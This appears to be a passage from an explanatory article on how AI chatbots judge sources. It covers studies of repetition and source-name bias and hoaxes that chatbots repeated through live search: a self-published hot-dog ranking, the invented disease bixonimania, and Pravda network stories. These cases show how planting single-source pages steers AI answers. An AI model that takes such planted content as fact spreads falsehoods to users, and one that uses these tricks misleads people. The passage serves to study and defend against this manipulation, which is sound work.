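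Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference. Finetuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by almost 80 per cent, including for types of source not used in training. These tests didn't let the models reason before answering, and real search results seldom repeat a claim word for word, so repetition may affect current chatbots less.

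Different models' opinions about sources aren't necessarily independent. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content but different source names. Where models had strong preferences, these were closely correlated across models, possibly because the models had trained on much of the same web text.

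Some of the preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for medical papers but only 19 per cent for papers on computer vision. Others depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time under its full name, but only 53 per cent under its social media handle. Khan and colleagues point out that impersonators could exploit a model's reliance on familiar names. They also found that telling models to ignore their source preferences mostly failed.

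A model's preference for a source can also outweigh the content. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested twelve models that search on a user's behalf. When the item from a preferred website met one fewer requirement than the item from a disfavoured website, the models chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. They almost never chose it when the websites were swapped. Supplying missing information about the items weakened the preference, so part of it may come from models using the source to infer missing details.

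### Hoaxes that chatbots repeated

In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little support a false claim needs for AI tools to repeat it. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, with himself in first place, and cited a South Dakota contest that never happened. His page was the only source for the ranking, yet ChatGPT and Google were repeating it within 24 hours, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The page could not have entered a model's training data that quickly, so the claim must have come from live search.

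A better method of weighing sources would not have helped much, because there was no other source to compare the page with. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that almost nobody had been searching for the topic, which made it easy to dominate. A search system could still have detected and reported that there was only one source.

Companies use the same trick for profit. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44 per cent of cases, it drew on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. These claims also come through search, and the companies making them have an obvious interest in the answer.

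An invented disease called bixonimania appeared to have more support. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team posted two blog entries and two research papers about it in early 2024. They left clues that the disease was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper said outright that it was made up. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called the disease "relatively rare", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether they had it.

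The team wanted to show how false text passes from training data into answers, but the timing suggests that these first answers came from live search. Developers usually finish collecting training text months before they release a model, and Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The published accounts don't establish whether the first answers from Gemini and ChatGPT also came from live search. By 2026 the claim could have come from either training data or search. Futurism reports that ChatGPT answered in March 2026 that the disease was probably made up and, a few days later, that it was real.

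All four documents came from one team, so there was one independent source at most. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the fake papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their article. Their article looked like separate confirmation but only repeated the fake papers' claims. A system that treated all five documents as independent, and each as right 60 per cent of the time, would move from even odds to 7.6 to 1 in favour of the disease being real. Counting them as one source would give only 1.5 to 1, and reading the acknowledgements should have brought the odds close to zero.

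The pro-Russian Pravda network planted stories that chatbots probably found through live search. These stories also had only one independent source, so repeating them across many of the network's websites did not confirm them.

An article correcting a false claim can look like support for it. After Germain revealed his hoax, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published her own hot-dog ranking with herself on top, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. He suspects that his BBC article contributed to this, because it repeated the claim while explaining that it was false.
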